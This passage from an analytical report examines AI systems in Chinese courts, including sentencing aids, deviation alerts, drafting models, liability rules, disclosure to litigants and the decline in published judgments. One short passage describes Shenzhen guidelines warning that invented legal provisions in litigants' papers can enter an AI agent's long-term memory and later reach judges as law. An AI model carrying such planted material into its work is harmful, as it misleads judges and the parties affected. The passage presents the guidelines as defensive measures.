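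The 10 is the weakest part of this calculation. A reversal can count against the judge in either case, and lifelong liability formally spares a judge who had a defensible legal reason for departing from the software. But that judge may have to defend the reason years later to people who can see the software's warning, whereas a judge who followed the software can point to it. Judges might well overestimate the legal risk too, and their choice depends on the risk they perceive.

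The 2 points for explaining apply in some designs but not in others. CGTN (2022), the international channel of China's state broadcaster, described a warning that would require the judge to explain why a draft differs from similar cases. Ordinary similar-case push doesn't require an explanation. This may be why the same judges can seem both indifferent to AI and cowed by it, because they can ignore a push without consequences but may face serious ones for ignoring an alert that a division head can see.

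Following a wrong suggestion also causes the judge less trouble if nobody appeals. A defendant who has already agreed to the sentence is less likely to appeal, so the 4 in the table might fall to 1. Following the suggestion is then less trouble than writing the explanation, even if the judge is certain the suggestion is wrong. The table covers only the consequences for the judge, so it omits the extra months the defendant spends in prison.

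Some judges do care about those months, and others will make the effort to be right. The table also omits referral to the adjudication committee, which takes time and is therefore more realistic for a hard case than for a routine theft.

### Using a system to back a decision

A judge can also decide first and then use the software to support the decision. In the pattern Liu and Li describe in Shenzhen, judges normally work in this order.

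Judges may also look for earlier cases to support a conclusion they have already reached. The judges in Xu's study mostly used guiding cases they had found themselves and rarely followed the ones that litigants cited. That would fit this explanation, but it would fit equally well if the judges didn't read the litigants' citations. We can't tell from a published judgment whether the judge found the case before or after reaching the conclusion.

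### Overrides and before-and-after comparisons

No published study appears to measure how often Chinese judges override a system's advice. The gap extends beyond China. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on AI in pretrial, sentencing and parole decisions. It finds that little is known about how judges respond to such advice, and that the advice has had modest effects at most so far.

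A count of overrides would also be easy to misread. Suppose a judge sees 100 suggested sentences and departs from 5. The judge may have independently agreed with the other 95, or may have preferred a different sentence in 20 cases but followed the software in 15 of them. The override rate is 5% either way, but in the second scenario the software changed 15 sentences. To tell which happened, someone would have to record the judge's intended sentence before the suggestion appeared.

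There also seems to be no study that compares Chinese courts before and after they adopted such a system, with other courts as a control, on the spread of sentences, reversals or speed. The figures from An County come closest. Its trials became faster, and the share of its appealed cases that the higher court changed or sent back fell from 1.88% in 2019 to 0.78% in 2024. But parties' satisfaction fell in the surveys of 2022 to 2024, and there is no comparison court. If a neighbouring court without the software had cut its trials by 25 days over the same period, only 13 of the 38 days An County saved could be due to the technology. Higher courts usually tried a system in a few places before extending it to the rest, so the courts still waiting for it could have served as the comparison.

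Surveys have mostly questioned people other than judges. Judicature's *Technology changing justice in China* presents research based on about 1,000 internet users and more than 100 people seeking legal aid, but no judges. In late 2025, American researchers wrote to 502 randomly chosen federal judges, and 112 replied, according to LawNext's *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work* (2026). More than 60% of those who replied had used generative AI in their work, but fewer than a quarter used it daily or weekly. Even a survey this small distinguishes judges who have tried a tool from those who rely on it, which the Chinese figures on access do not. A similar survey in China would have to be anonymous to be worth much, because superiors there evaluate judges on both ignoring the software and following it blindly, which could discourage them from admitting to either.

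## Rules on AI use and liability for wrong judgments

The written rules partly determine whether judges have good reason to fear blame for trusting or ignoring software. The national rules are in the Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, whose 20 articles took effect on 8 December 2022. The Oxford institute calls them a policy guideline rather than an enforceable regulation, and in August 2025 it still considered them the main guidance on AI in the courts.

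### What the 2022 opinions require

The official English translation makes the opinions look stricter than they are, because "shall" appears in nearly every article. In the Chinese text, the Supreme People's Court used *yingdang*, the usual legal word for "shall", only once. The firm prohibitions are all in the general principles. Most of the later articles begin with "strengthen", and several list tools for courts to "support", with no way to tell whether a court has complied.

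| Article | Rule | Who has to act | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | AI may not replace the judge | Judges and panels | Prohibition |
| 5 | AI output is only a reference, in trials and in supervision | Judges and court leaders | Limit on use |
| 5 | Users may decline AI help or stop using it at any time | Courts, which have to allow it | Right |
| 6 | Every part of a system is open to review, evaluation and registration | "Relevant responsible parties" | Principle |
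| 6 | A new product comes with a clear account of its functions, performance and limits | Nobody named | Duty |
| 7 | Courts improve their mechanisms for investigating responsibility | Courts | Aim |
| 20 | Courts use ethics committees, compliance reviews and security assessments | Courts | Aim |

The SPC attached no penalty to any of these rules. Article 5 says AI may not replace the judge, however advanced it becomes, but a breach would be hard to prove because a judge who signs a draft unread has still formally made the decision. A judge who always followed the software's suggestions would break the reference-only rule, but a court would have little ground to discipline that judge as long as the judgments were right.

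That rule also covers supervision. A division head who receives a deviation warning may treat it only as a reference, so he or she must look at the case before concluding that the judge made a mistake.

The right to decline AI help may not let judges refuse AI that monitors them. Article 10 encourages courts to use deviation warnings and automatic checks for irregular conduct as management tools. The user of such a tool may be the court leader, and then the judge has no right to decline it. In Shanghai, judges must respond to alerts within a set time, and in Yibin, the platform can freeze a case until the judge has reported to a leader. These practices violate Article 5 only if a judge counts as a user of a system that monitors the judge. The opinions don't settle that, and they don't name anyone a judge could complain to.

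The English version of Article 6 assigns the review to "relevant authoritative entities," which sounds like an outside regulator. The Chinese phrase is closer to "relevant responsible parties" and could include the court that uses the system. The word *yingdang* ("shall" or "should") appears only once, in the same article's duty to explain a new product to its users. It is unclear whether the court or the developer must give this explanation.

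Article 20 does not specify who sits on an ethics committee, when the committee must review a system, or whether it can stop one. Article 7 comes closest to a rule on liability for AI, but it leaves courts to develop the mechanism for investigating responsibility, without specifying who would investigate whom.

### Later rules

In March 2026, the president of the Supreme People's Court, Zhang Jun, told the national legislature that courts would develop AI trial aids "steadily and prudently" and keep them auxiliary. In the same report, the court stated that only judges can bear judicial responsibility. The 2022 wording, that responsibility "ultimately" falls on whoever decides the case, leaves more room for someone else to share it. But a statement in a work report is not a legal rule. Judicial responsibility also means answering for how a case was decided, so the statement doesn't release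 a software company from its contract.

In September 2026 the SPC issued 24 provisions on disputes between parties over AI. In *The Evolving Relationship Between the National People’s Congress* (Supreme People's Court Monitor, 2026), Finder describes how the SPC drafted them and calls them its first policy document devoted to such disputes. Zhao writes in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the parts on court proceedings cover AI-generated evidence and the use of AI by lawyers and litigants. Neither account mentions a rule for the courts' own AI systems.

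Neither the SPC nor any province seems to have issued a general rule on those systems since the 2022 opinions. The most detailed later text is a set of Shenzhen guidelines for AI agents, dated May 2026. Zhuang Liu is one of the two drafters. The guidelines are a reference for courts and developers and do not bind them.

The guidelines try to use the software itself to limit how much judges rely on AI. An agent may not offer a "judgment suggestion" or a one-click conclusion in place of the judge's decision, and the system should block requests for one. A multi-step process must pause at every key decision for a person to confirm it, and the system must log everything the agent does. The drafters fear that judges will otherwise hand over so much of the work on evidence and facts that they will be responsible in name only.

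These limits are in tension with national policy. The SPC's 2022 opinions encourage aids to adjudication in every type of case, and sentencing aids are meant to suggest a result. An agent that followed the Shenzhen guidelines might have to refuse to give help that courts elsewhere offer.

### When a judge is liable

No penalty is specific to AI, so the general rules on judges' conduct apply. The Oxford institute describes two kinds of committee under the Judges Law. Each court has an evaluation committee, which assesses its judges' performance, ethics and skill. The SPC and the provincial-level courts have disciplinary committees, which determine whether a judge acted with intent or gross negligence.

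Judges are liable for wrong judgments for life, so a judge who signs an AI draft in 2026 may have to explain it in 2046. By then the court will probably have replaced the model many times. Unless the court has kept the draft and the log, nobody will be able to tell which sentences the judge wrote.

### A drafted passage that misstates the law

Suppose the 75-year-old pedestrian with osteoporosis crossed on a green light and suffered 200,000 yuan in losses. The judge thinks a frail victim should recover less and asks a language model to draft the reasons. According to the draft, courts may reduce compensation in proportion to the victim's physical weakness. The draft cites the provision on a victim's fault, which is real but doesn't apply, because frailty isn't fault. The judge signs it, and the pedestrian receives 150,000 yuan.

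The committee cannot discipline the judge for the wrong judgment alone. It also has to consider what the judge knew and how careless the judge was. The findings below only interpret the general standard, because no published decision seems to apply it to an AI draft.

| What the judge did | Likely finding |
|---|---|
| Knew the passage was wrong and kept it | Intent |
| Kept it although the pedestrian's lawyer had cited Guiding Case 24 | Probably gross negligence |
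| Signed without looking up the provision, and nobody had objected | Negligence, perhaps gross |
| Looked up the provision and misread it | Ordinary mistake |

The third situation is the hardest to judge and may well be the most common. Whether skipping the check is grossly negligent depends on what a reasonable judge would do, which may change. If most judges come to trust the provisions that the software retrieves, a judge who does the same is no more careless than the others, so the standard of care would fall as reliance on the software grows.

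A judge who can reasonably defend having read the law differently is also not liable. When the mistaken reading comes from the software's draft, the draft already contains a well-written argument for it, which the judge might use as a defence. The committee would have trouble telling whether the judge actually held that view or just took it from the draft.

Even gross negligence leads to liability only if the consequences are serious. They probably aren't serious if the appeal court restores the missing 50,000 yuan, but they would be if a similar mistake in a criminal case had kept a defendant in prison for two extra years.

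This threshold works badly for errors that software repeats. Suppose the same model puts the same misstatement into 300 judgments, each by a different judge, and each judgment costs a victim 50,000 yuan. The victims lose 15 million yuan in total, but each judge has made one small mistake, and perhaps none meets the test for discipline. The rule applies to each judge and judgment separately, so it does not address the model's error that caused all the losses.

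The cause of a wrong judgment may even lie in another case. The Shenzhen guidelines warn that a litigant's papers can contain legal provisions or cases that an AI model invented. An AI agent with long-term memory may carry these into later, unrelated cases, where a judge could receive them as law. The guidelines therefore tell courts to keep each case's memory separate and to take legal knowledge only from certified databases.

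### Who else could answer

A court leader may also have read the draft. According to the Supreme People's Court, leaders reviewed 14.163 million cases in 2025, equal to 39% of the cases courts closed that year. Zhu (2026), in *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report, Part II*, describes this review as a notable concern of Zhang Jun's.

Suppose a division head saw an alert that the draft judgment in the pedestrian's case might conflict with Guiding Case 24, dismissed it and agreed to the draft. The division head would have consented to the judgment without formally deciding the case. Yibin holds leaders accountable for neglecting supervision, and that rule might cover the division head. Even this is uncertain, because an alert is only for reference, and a leader who considered it and disagreed has arguably supervised the case. If the division head had instead sent the case to the adjudication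 committee and the committee had made the same mistake, the members who voted with the majority would be responsible.

The court that bought the system has more control over it than the judge does. It chooses the product, decides when to install updates and sets the caseload that determines how long a judge can spend on checking. Under the Shenzhen guidelines, the technical department and the trial management department are jointly responsible for approving each tool that an agent may use. They must re-evaluate these tools regularly and be able to undo a faulty change. These are the clearest duties that any of the rules assign to a court's managers, but again there is no penalty for neglecting them.

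Local courts may also have less choice in future. The Supreme People's Court (SPC) is moving all courts onto a single national platform, which it has already piloted in provinces such as Zhejiang and Sichuan. If a fault in that platform misleads judges across the country, the SPC will be best able to correct it, and the SPC also writes the rules on who is responsible.

The technology company iFlytek's sales to courts, police and other legal authorities came to 728 million yuan in 2023. In *The Participation of Technology Companies in Judicial AI and Its Regulation* (2025), Zheng Xi, a law professor in Beijing, argues that such companies have some influence over court procedure as well as supplying technology. In Hefei, for example, iFlytek and a local court set up a centre that handles the delivery of documents, hearing schedules and transcripts. Zheng also thinks that companies take part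 in judging, because their products affect how judges assess evidence and which result they choose.

He considers it extremely hard to hold the companies to account. Courts lack the technical knowledge to inspect their products, and the algorithms are protected as trade secrets. There are no clear standards for deciding what counts as a fault, and a company has little reason to pay for strict supervision of itself. Judges in basic courts complained to him about poor systems, and some refused to use them. He wants suppliers to compete, and he wants rules for removing a company that provides a bad product or behaves improperly.

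His proposals wouldn't necessarily make the company pay for the misstated law. The statutes he cites for holding companies liable deal with data and network security, so they fit a leaked case file better than a bad legal argument. He would also exempt companies whose error rate stayed within an accepted technical standard. If that standard allowed a 2% error rate, a system that drafted 10,000 passages could get 200 wrong without the company being at fault, and judges would have to catch them all.

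The pedestrian might try to sue the company directly. In Zhao's account of the September 2026 opinions, a person harmed by AI generally has to prove that the defendant was at fault. The company could reply that its product was only an aid and that a judge had approved the passage. The court that bought the product would have a stronger claim under its contract, if the contract covers legal errors.

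### Known sanctions

There appears to be no public record of a Chinese judge being sanctioned for using AI. In 2025 the authorities dealt with 9 staff members of the Supreme People's Court (SPC) and 995 of local courts for abusing their powers over trials or enforcement. The SPC published only totals, which don't show whether AI played a part in any of the cases.

Judges have, however, caught lawyers submitting false material collected with AI. A district court in Yichang, Hubei province, admonished one in open court, as Jimu News reported in *案号是假的，案例是错的* (2026). The lawyer had submitted cases to support a client's claim. One case number didn't exist, another belonged to an unrelated criminal case, and the text of a judicial interpretation had been altered. The lawyer said that an assistant had collected the material with AI and that nobody had checked it fully.

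This doesn't mean judges make fewer such mistakes. A judge and an opponent both read what a lawyer submits, and each has a reason to look for errors. When a judge's draft contains an error, an appeal court can correct the legal mistake without asking how it arose.

### Responsibility without control

The case for making the judge alone responsible is that it gives one identifiable person a reason to check. If a judge, a division head and a company could share the blame, each might assume that another had looked up the provision. The judge also knows the file and has heard the parties, and so may notice a misstatement that an engineer might miss.

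The strength of that reason depends on how likely a judge is to be disciplined. Suppose, using invented figures, that one draft in 100 seriously misstates the law, and that one in 1,000 of the misstatements a judge misses leads to discipline. A judge with Shenzhen's average caseload of 744 cases a year who signed one draft per case without checking it would let through about seven misstatements a year and could expect discipline once in 134 years. A judge who cared only about discipline wouldn't spend 20 minutes checking each draft, which would take 248 hours, or 31 working days, a year.

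Most judges presumably care about more than that, but their other motives compete with the pressure to close cases, and the threat of discipline alone adds little.

Zheng Xi, by contrast, argues that judges can fairly be held responsible for their decisions only if the decisions are really theirs. If software and the company behind it influence the result, he expects everyone involved to blame someone else. He also suggests that judges report technical problems through the court's administrative departments, which would keep company staff away from pending cases and protect judges from improper influence. However, judges then couldn't ask the developer directly to correct a fault.

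A judge who distrusts the software is formally free to stop using it, but a judge who drafts every judgment without it still has to keep up with colleagues who use it. The judge also needs to know when distrust is justified. According to the Oxford institute, there is no unified national training, and the training local courts offer is generally optional. Sessions often cover how the tools work, their limitations and the principle that AI may not replace the judge.

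The Supreme People's Court (SPC) gives little weight to training in AI. In its 2022 opinions, training appears in Article 18, alongside publicity and funding, as a way to get court staff to take part. An annex on judges' education in its 2026 work report mentions an intelligent system to help train them, but no training in checking AI drafts. Zheng Xi proposes teaching judges to recognise anchoring. It seems unreasonable to treat a missed error as gross negligence if the court never taught the judge where such errors occur.

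Who should be held responsible depends on the kind of error. A judge can find a misapplied provision by reading it, so it is fair to hold the judge responsible for the pedestrian's lost 50,000 yuan. But a judge can't tell from one file that the software tends to leave out evidence that favours tenants, or that an update has removed a provision from its database. *Chinese Supreme Court judge says AI efficient in assisting courts* (Yoo, 2025) reports that Liu Guixiang, an SPC judge, has warned of bias and a lack of transparency in judicial AI. Blaming judges for faults they can't see won't make them more careful, and it gives the people who could correct those faults less reason to do so.

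Courts could hold those people to account without excusing the judge. Under the SPC's September 2026 opinions, a court hearing a dispute over harm from AI should consider, among other things, how far each party could foresee and control the risk. If the SPC applied the same test to its own systems, the judge would be responsible when nobody looked up a provision, and the company or the technical department would be responsible when nobody tested an update. Article 7 of the 2022 opinions already calls for a mechanism that could assign responsibility this way.

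Such a mechanism could begin by requiring the technical department to tell judges about every fault it finds. That would also make gross negligence easier to assess. A judge who relied on the passage about physical weakness before the notice made an understandable mistake, but a judge who signed the same passage a month later did so despite the warning.

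## What litigants and outsiders can check

If a court found a fault in its software and warned its judges, the people those judges had already sentenced would probably hear nothing about it. The SPC's 2022 opinions call for AI systems that are open to review, but the Oxford institute points out that they don't specify whether courts must tell the parties that they used AI. Litigants therefore have to rely on what they can see for themselves. Researchers and journalists depend mostly on published judgments.

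### One defendant's case

Suppose a man drove the van while a friend burgled a warehouse. He has a previous conviction, and he confesses. With the percentages from the earlier sentencing example, his baseline is 36 months, and his sentence as an accessory should be 27.7 months. But the software that reads the case file misses that he only drove, and it calculates 36 × (1 + 0.2 − 0.1), or 39.6 months. The mistake could add about a year to his sentence.

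| Stage | Possible use of AI | What the defence sees | What it can contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police | Checking the file for missing evidence | The evidence | Whether the evidence is authentic, relevant and legally obtained |
| Prosecution | Reviewing the file, drafting, suggesting a sentence | The charge and the recommended sentence | The recommendation, before the defendant agrees to it |
| Trial | Summarising the file, finding similar cases, suggesting a sentence | Nothing, unless the judge mentions it | The facts and the law |
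| Before judgment | Drafting reasons, warning of a deviation | Only the final judgment | Nothing until the appeal |
| Appeal | The same tools in a higher court | The first judgment | Mistakes that show in the judgment |

The man's best chance to object comes before the trial. Since April 2025, prosecutors across Anhui have had a system that reviews files, drafts documents and looks for inconsistencies, and some prosecutors elsewhere use Little Judge Bao to suggest sentences. The man sees only a recommendation of, say, 40 months. His lawyer can object without knowing about the software, but has to notice before the man signs that the recommendation leaves out his role as an accessory.

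If he signs, the judge may still notice the error. The high court of Jiangsu has a platform that issues a warning when a sentence deviates by more than a fixed threshold, according to the Oxford institute. The correct sentence here is 30% below the software's figure, so if the threshold were 25%, a judge who drafted the correct sentence would receive a warning. If the judge then raised the sentence, the man would never learn that the draft had been shorter.

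He can still appeal on the ground that the court overlooked his minor role. Under the Criminal Procedure Law, the appeal court reviews both the facts and the law, so it can correct the sentence even if no one mentions AI.

It is much harder to challenge a suggestion that leaves no visible mistake. Suppose the software recognises that the defendant was an accessory but proposes a reduction of 20%, when the judge would otherwise have chosen 30%. The sentence of 31.7 months is lawful. His only complaint is that the software's suggestion added four months, and the evidence is in a log his lawyer cannot read. An appeal court must order a new trial if a breach of procedure may have made the first one unfair, but withholding the suggestion from the defence does not seem to breach any rule. The lawyer could argue that AI had replaced the judge, which the 2022 opinions forbid, but the opinions are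 only guidance, and he would need the log to prove this too. No reported appeal seems to have been decided on a court's own use of AI.

The court may not have a log either if a judge uses a commercial model privately. Zhuang Liu told Yicai that many judges, in China and abroad, already use models such as DeepSeek or ChatGPT this way. He considers this a reason to give them an official system, which would be safer and easier to control.

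Prosecutors are better equipped than defence lawyers to find mistakes after a trial. From December 2022 to June 2023, nine prosecutors' offices piloted software that reads criminal judgments and identifies possible grounds for challenging them. Defence lawyers can use Fa Xiaotao, a program that finds similar cases and counts their outcomes, but it cannot show them what the court's software suggested.

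### The AI that litigants do see

Civil litigants can consult some of the courts' AI at terminals in the lobby. Zhiyu Li, a law professor at Durham, described these terminals to Qiao in *How Technology is Changing Justice in China*. They give people their percentage chance of winning, supposedly based on judgments in similar cases, and list the money, time and damage to relationships that a lawsuit would involve. Some also draft the complaint.

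The courts use these predictions to encourage settlements. Chen and Li (2020), in *How Will Technology Change the Face of Chinese Justice?*, quote a court president in Shandong who said that over 90% of people calmed down after reading their risk report. They also cite a newspaper story about a company representative in Beijing who asked for mediation as soon as the machine predicted his company would probably lose.

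When Qiao asked how accurate the predictions were, Li explained what they were based on but gave no accuracy figure. A party who settles because of a wrong prediction will probably never learn that it was wrong, since there will be no judgment to compare it with. Chen and Li still think such a machine may be fairer than the judges who used to bully people into settling, because it at least refers to the parties' legal rights.

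### Stricter rules for litigants

Courts ask litigants for much more openness about AI than they offer. In 2025 the Xiamen Maritime Court was deciding whether an arbitration agreement was valid when it noted that the claimant's lawyer might have used AI to prepare a submission. Drawing on guidance for arbitrators, it held that anyone whose use of AI may materially affect the substance of a case must disclose it in full. This was reportedly the first such ruling in China. According to the Oxford institute, the lawyer had to provide:

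- the names of the AI tools;
- what they were used for, such as legal research or drafting;
- a record of exactly which passages or evidence they had helped with;
- an assurance that a lawyer or another qualified person had checked the result;
- a commitment to follow the law on data security, privacy and confidentiality.

That September the court issued trial guidelines that reportedly go further. Litigants who use AI on evidence, important facts or anything else that could affect the outcome must also disclose their prompts, the data they entered, the tool's settings and how they checked its output.

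The SPC's opinions of September 2026 set a simpler national rule. According to Zhao, anyone who uses AI to prepare a filing or a report on similar cases must verify the laws and cases it cites, disclose the use of AI and answer for the content. An SPC official said in Southern Metropolis Daily's *最高法答南都* (2026) that litigants cannot use an AI hallucination as an excuse. The newspaper gives the example of a 2025 shareholding dispute in Tongzhou, Beijing, in which the court's judgment severely criticised the claimant's lawyer for submitting invented cases without checking them.

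A Shenzhen judge could meet most of the Xiamen requirements fairly easily by naming the system, saying that it summarised the facts and drafted the reasons, and marking the passages it wrote. The court should already have much of this information because the system records corrections.

One reason to treat judges differently from lawyers is that a lawyer may want to mislead the court, whereas a judge has no side to win for. Judges also don't disclose which clerk drafted a paragraph, and a losing party might appeal over every sentence a model helped write. These are good arguments against labelling each passage of a judgment, because the parties can test the reasons by reading them. They are weaker for a model's summaries and suggested penalties, which can affect the outcome without appearing in the judgment.

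The court could also show both sides the model's summary before the hearing. In the case of the pedestrian who crossed against a red light, the driver's lawyer knows the file and has a strong reason to check the summary, so they would immediately notice that it left out the light. They could then point out the omission before the judge had made a decision.

### Fewer published judgments

People outside a case have to rely mainly on China Judgments Online. The number of judgments added to it each year fell by almost three quarters between 2020 and 2023 and has since partly recovered, according to figures in Yicai.

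| Year | Judgments published | Compared with 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 19.2 million | 100% |
| 2021 | 14.9 million | 78% |
| 2022 | 10.4 million | 54% |
| 2023 | 5.0 million | 26% |
| 2024 | 9.7 million | 50% |
| 2025 | 11.0 million | 57% |

Meanwhile, the number of cases the courts resolved rose from 28.7 million in 2020 to 36.2 million in 2025, according to the Supreme People's Court. That makes about 67 published judgments for every 100 resolved cases in 2020, and 30 in 2025. These are not true publication rates, because the totals include enforcement cases and settlements, many of which produce nothing that a court is supposed to publish. But the ratio is unlikely to have halved unless courts became more selective about what they published or the mix of cases changed a great deal.

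In 2023 the SPC's general office ordered the creation of a national library of judgments, which opened in January 2024. Only court staff can search it, through the courts' internal network. It is separate from the public People's Court Case Library. Judges can therefore look up rulings that the parties' lawyers may be unable to find.

Courts have some ordinary reasons for not publishing cases. Benjamin Liebman, a law professor at Columbia University and one of Stern's co-authors, told Wang in *Transparency, AI, and the Future of Chinese Courts* that mediated and family cases aren't supposed to go online. Digitising documents takes time and money, and local courts did not always treat it as a priority. He also sees fairly good evidence that courts hold back sensitive cases, such as those involving powerful companies. The SPC said it limited search results because companies were copying so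 much data that ordinary users had trouble using the site. Liebman suspects it was also uneasy about companies repackaging and selling the data.

Slow digitisation is a poor explanation for the fall after 2020, since courts by then had electronic files for most new cases. Limits on searching might deter companies, but they don't require courts to upload less. Privacy is a better reason, because someone can lose a job over a judgment published years earlier. But courts could protect people by removing more personal details while still publishing the offence, the facts that affected the sentence and the result.

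Publication can also protect judges. Liebman says a judge under pressure can reply that the judgment is going online and nothing can be done. Publication has also helped the public check the courts. Qiao recalls that after the case of a woman in Xuzhou, people found hundreds of judgments about kidnapped women and saw how light the sentences had been.

### How selection changes the norm

To check a sentencing norm, an outsider needs the judgments the software used to calculate it. Suppose a province's courts have issued 1,000 theft judgments with the same recorded facts. The sentence was 12 months in 800 of them and 24 months in the other 200. The courts publish 60% of the judgments with the shorter sentence but only 20% of those with the longer one, perhaps because longer sentences attract more criticism.

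| | All judgments | Published judgments |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 800 | 480 |
| 24 months | 200 | 40 |
| Average sentence | 14.4 months | 12.9 months |
| Standard deviation | 4.8 months | 3.2 months |

If the court's software flagged draft sentences more than 30% above the average of all 1,000 judgments, it would not flag one of 18 months, which is 25% above. A defence lawyer using the public record would find the same sentence 39% above the average there. The lawyer can't tell whether the software is faulty or uses different data.

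The published sentences also vary a third less than the full set, and a researcher could wrongly attribute that difference to a new sentencing aid. A model trained on the public record would estimate that only one thief in 13 gets 24 months, when the true figure is one in five. Adding ten times as many judgments selected in the same way would not correct these errors.

A researcher who knew the publication rates could correct the figures by counting each short sentence 1/0.6 times and each long one 1/0.2 times, which gives 800 and 200 again. The courts could make this possible without putting more judgments online, by publishing the total number of judgments for each offence and length of sentence. To reproduce the norm for a particular defendant, the researcher would still need the software's list of facts and the weight it gives each one.

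In *A Methodological Review of the Use of Judgments in Legal Research* (2022), He Ting, a law professor at Beijing Normal University, examined how scholars deal with such problems. He Ting and three assistants went through 2,967 criminal law articles published in leading journals between 2014 and 2019, and found 452 that used judgments as data or examples. Scholars usually don't know how many judgments exist on their subject, and publication rates vary by province and type of case. Courts also upload judgments in bursts at the end of a quarter or a year, so search results depend on the date of the search. Yet only 40 of the 142 quantitative articles that took judgments from online databases gave that date.

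The 47 articles that relied most fully on judgments were hardly more careful. Twenty-one of them discussed how widely their findings applied, and 20 of those extended the findings beyond the sample. Only one said this would need further testing.

He Ting also gives the example of requests to exclude illegally obtained evidence. A study of 1,459 cases found by searching for "illegal evidence" concluded that courts looked into most such requests and granted about a tenth. A field study of several courts from about the same time found that defendants seldom made these requests and that courts very rarely excluded anything. Part of the difference may come from the search term, because the search misses judgments that never mention illegal evidence.

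He Ting's sample ends before the number of published judgments fell, so the problem is worse for more recent studies. It also affects some of the best evidence on Chinese sentencing. Bai's figures on traffic cases, for example, show how predictable published sentences were, but unpublished sentences may have been more or less predictable. He Ting recommends that researchers who use judgments explain how they chose their sample and compare it with other sources, such as official statistics, case files and interviews.

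### What courts and companies disclose

Courts and their suppliers are fairly open about how much data their systems use and how much time the systems save. In Inner Mongolia, Faxin Zhitui, a program that produces reports on similar cases, is said to search more than 120 million judgments. Hainan's high court says that its drafting software cuts the time needed to write judgments by 70% and to prepare all procedural documents by up to 90%. The Oxford institute repeats these figures, which come without an error rate.

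Shenzhen discloses more than most. From Liu's research, outsiders know what kinds of texts its developers used for training and roughly how large the first model was. But Yicai doesn't name the model or the company behind it. Liu bases his assurance that the system rarely invents facts on its design and on what judges have told him, not on a published test. To check this, an outsider would need to know which cases the developers tested the system on, how often it left out an important fact, whether it did worse for some groups of people, and whether anyone repeated the test after an update.

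Benjamin Chen told Qiao that the public cannot observe the tools judges use, so it is very hard to know whether an algorithm predicts the right sentence for a robbery. He and Li had to rely on judges' accounts, which were mostly unenthusiastic. Liebman thinks algorithms shift power to the people who write them. American academics, journalists and civil society groups have examined software that predicts whether a prisoner is dangerous, but Liebman told Wang that China lacks such independent checks. He also said that nobody in China was yet asking how to tell whether an algorithm was correct. Zheng Xi and other Chinese scholars now ask this in print, but they don't have access to the systems either.

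The SPC recognises the difficulty when private companies are the defendants. If a copyright owner sues over AI-generated content, a developer who denies infringement must produce evidence of where its training data came from, how it trained the model and how the model works. Li Jian, a senior judge at the court, explained that the technology is complex and opaque and that outsiders cannot obtain this evidence themselves.

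The same is true of a defendant who suspects that the court's software misread his file. But the rule covers only copyright disputes, and the owner must first show that the AI produced the disputed content and that this content closely resembles the original. A criminal defendant could not meet an equivalent requirement, because nobody has to tell him that the court used AI.

### What the public thinks

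In early 2020, Chen and Li surveyed 1,050 internet users recruited by the survey company Qualtrics. Almost 88% expected big data and machine learning to make case outcomes more certain, and 91% thought that putting judgments online had increased public confidence in the courts. But if an algorithm and a lawyer disagreed about a case, 56% would trust the lawyer and 26% the algorithm.

The sample was younger than China's internet users as a whole and more urban (93% lived in cities, compared with 74%). Chen and Li also interviewed 114 people seeking legal aid in Shanghai, many of them older. Only 46 of them (40%) knew judgments were available online, compared with 88% of the internet users in the sample. Some people may also have been reluctant to criticise the courts, although Chen and Li let them skip questions.

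A more recent survey, conducted in 2025 by a centre at the University of International Business and Economics and other institutions, looks much less favourable. Fewer than a fifth of the internet users surveyed were willing to trust large language models in the judicial field. Yicai, which reported the survey in June 2026, doesn't give the sample size. The two surveys don't prove that trust has fallen sharply, because expecting technology to make the law more predictable is different from trusting a language model with a case. The first survey was also conducted before ChatGPT existed.

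Liu thinks some of the distrust comes from people wrongly imagining a machine that takes in a case and puts out a judgment. He proposes publishing all judgments so that the public can supervise the courts. This would remove the bias in the theft example, but readers still couldn't tell which judgments a model had helped to write. If each judgment also named the tools the judge had used, outsiders could at least compare reversal rates and sentences in cases decided with and without them.

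## Which findings apply to other courts and agencies

American judges see a risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant, judges in Brazil and Pakistan draft with language models, and many government agencies use software whose recommendations staff can reject. Some of the problems in Chinese courts could also occur in these places, while others depend on how China runs its courts.

### Separating institutions from design

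In China, court leaders have a strong hold on judges' careers, the Party leads the courts, and leaders must supervise politically sensitive cases. These institutions are older than the software, and few other countries have all of them. But any court or agency that buys such software has to decide:

- who receives an alert;
- what it costs an official to override the advice;
- whose actions the system records;
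- which data the norm comes from.

A Chinese finding about one of these design choices probably applies elsewhere if the same problem appears in a country without China's institutions. It would be better evidence if officials in the same institution acted differently when only the design changed, but such comparisons are rare.

The effect of a design choice also depends on the institution. An alert to a division head worries a Chinese judge because the division head influences promotions. The same alert to the chief judge of an American federal court might matter much less, because federal judges are appointed for life.

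### Databases that judges could ignore

The least intrusive design is a database that shows judges past sentences and leaves the decision to them. Several countries have tried this, and Cai Xilei, who wants China to build such a database, reviewed what happened to theirs.

| Place | Database | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Four provinces began a six-year trial in the late 1980s | It ended, mainly because data and computers cost too much |
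| New South Wales, Australia | A judicial commission collected more than 400,000 cases from 1990 to 1998 alone | Others took it as a model, though it ran into many difficulties |
| Scotland | High Court sentences, open only to judges and clerks | The courts shelved it when political pressure eased and money for updates was hard to find |
| Japan | 3,000 judgments at first, to help the lay judges who began sitting in 2009 | The Supreme Court later gave prosecutors and defence lawyers limited access |

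Courts in the Netherlands, Ireland and Israel had databases too, but Cai says little about how they fared.

Cai blames the Canadian and Scottish failures on money and politics, not the databases. That may be right, but Cai doesn't report how often judges used the databases. Low use could have contributed, because it is easier for a government to cut a database that few judges open. Cai also says the databases helped make sentencing more even, but gives no figures for that either.

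In the Chinese city that Ye studied, higher courts kept installing systems that judges seldom used. Scotland's database had no permanent body to maintain it. How long a tool lasts is therefore poor evidence that it is useful, because judges can lose a voluntary tool they like, and compulsory tools can stay in place for years even if judges don't like them.

The Scottish database let judges open the full judgment to see why an earlier court had chosen a sentence, a feature worth copying. Chinese judges said that summaries in the People's Court Case Library leave out too many facts, and access to full judgments would help with that. But Scottish defence lawyers had no access to the database, so they could not have pointed out a misleading comparison. Japan dealt with part of that problem by gradually opening access.

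### Risk scores that judges often override

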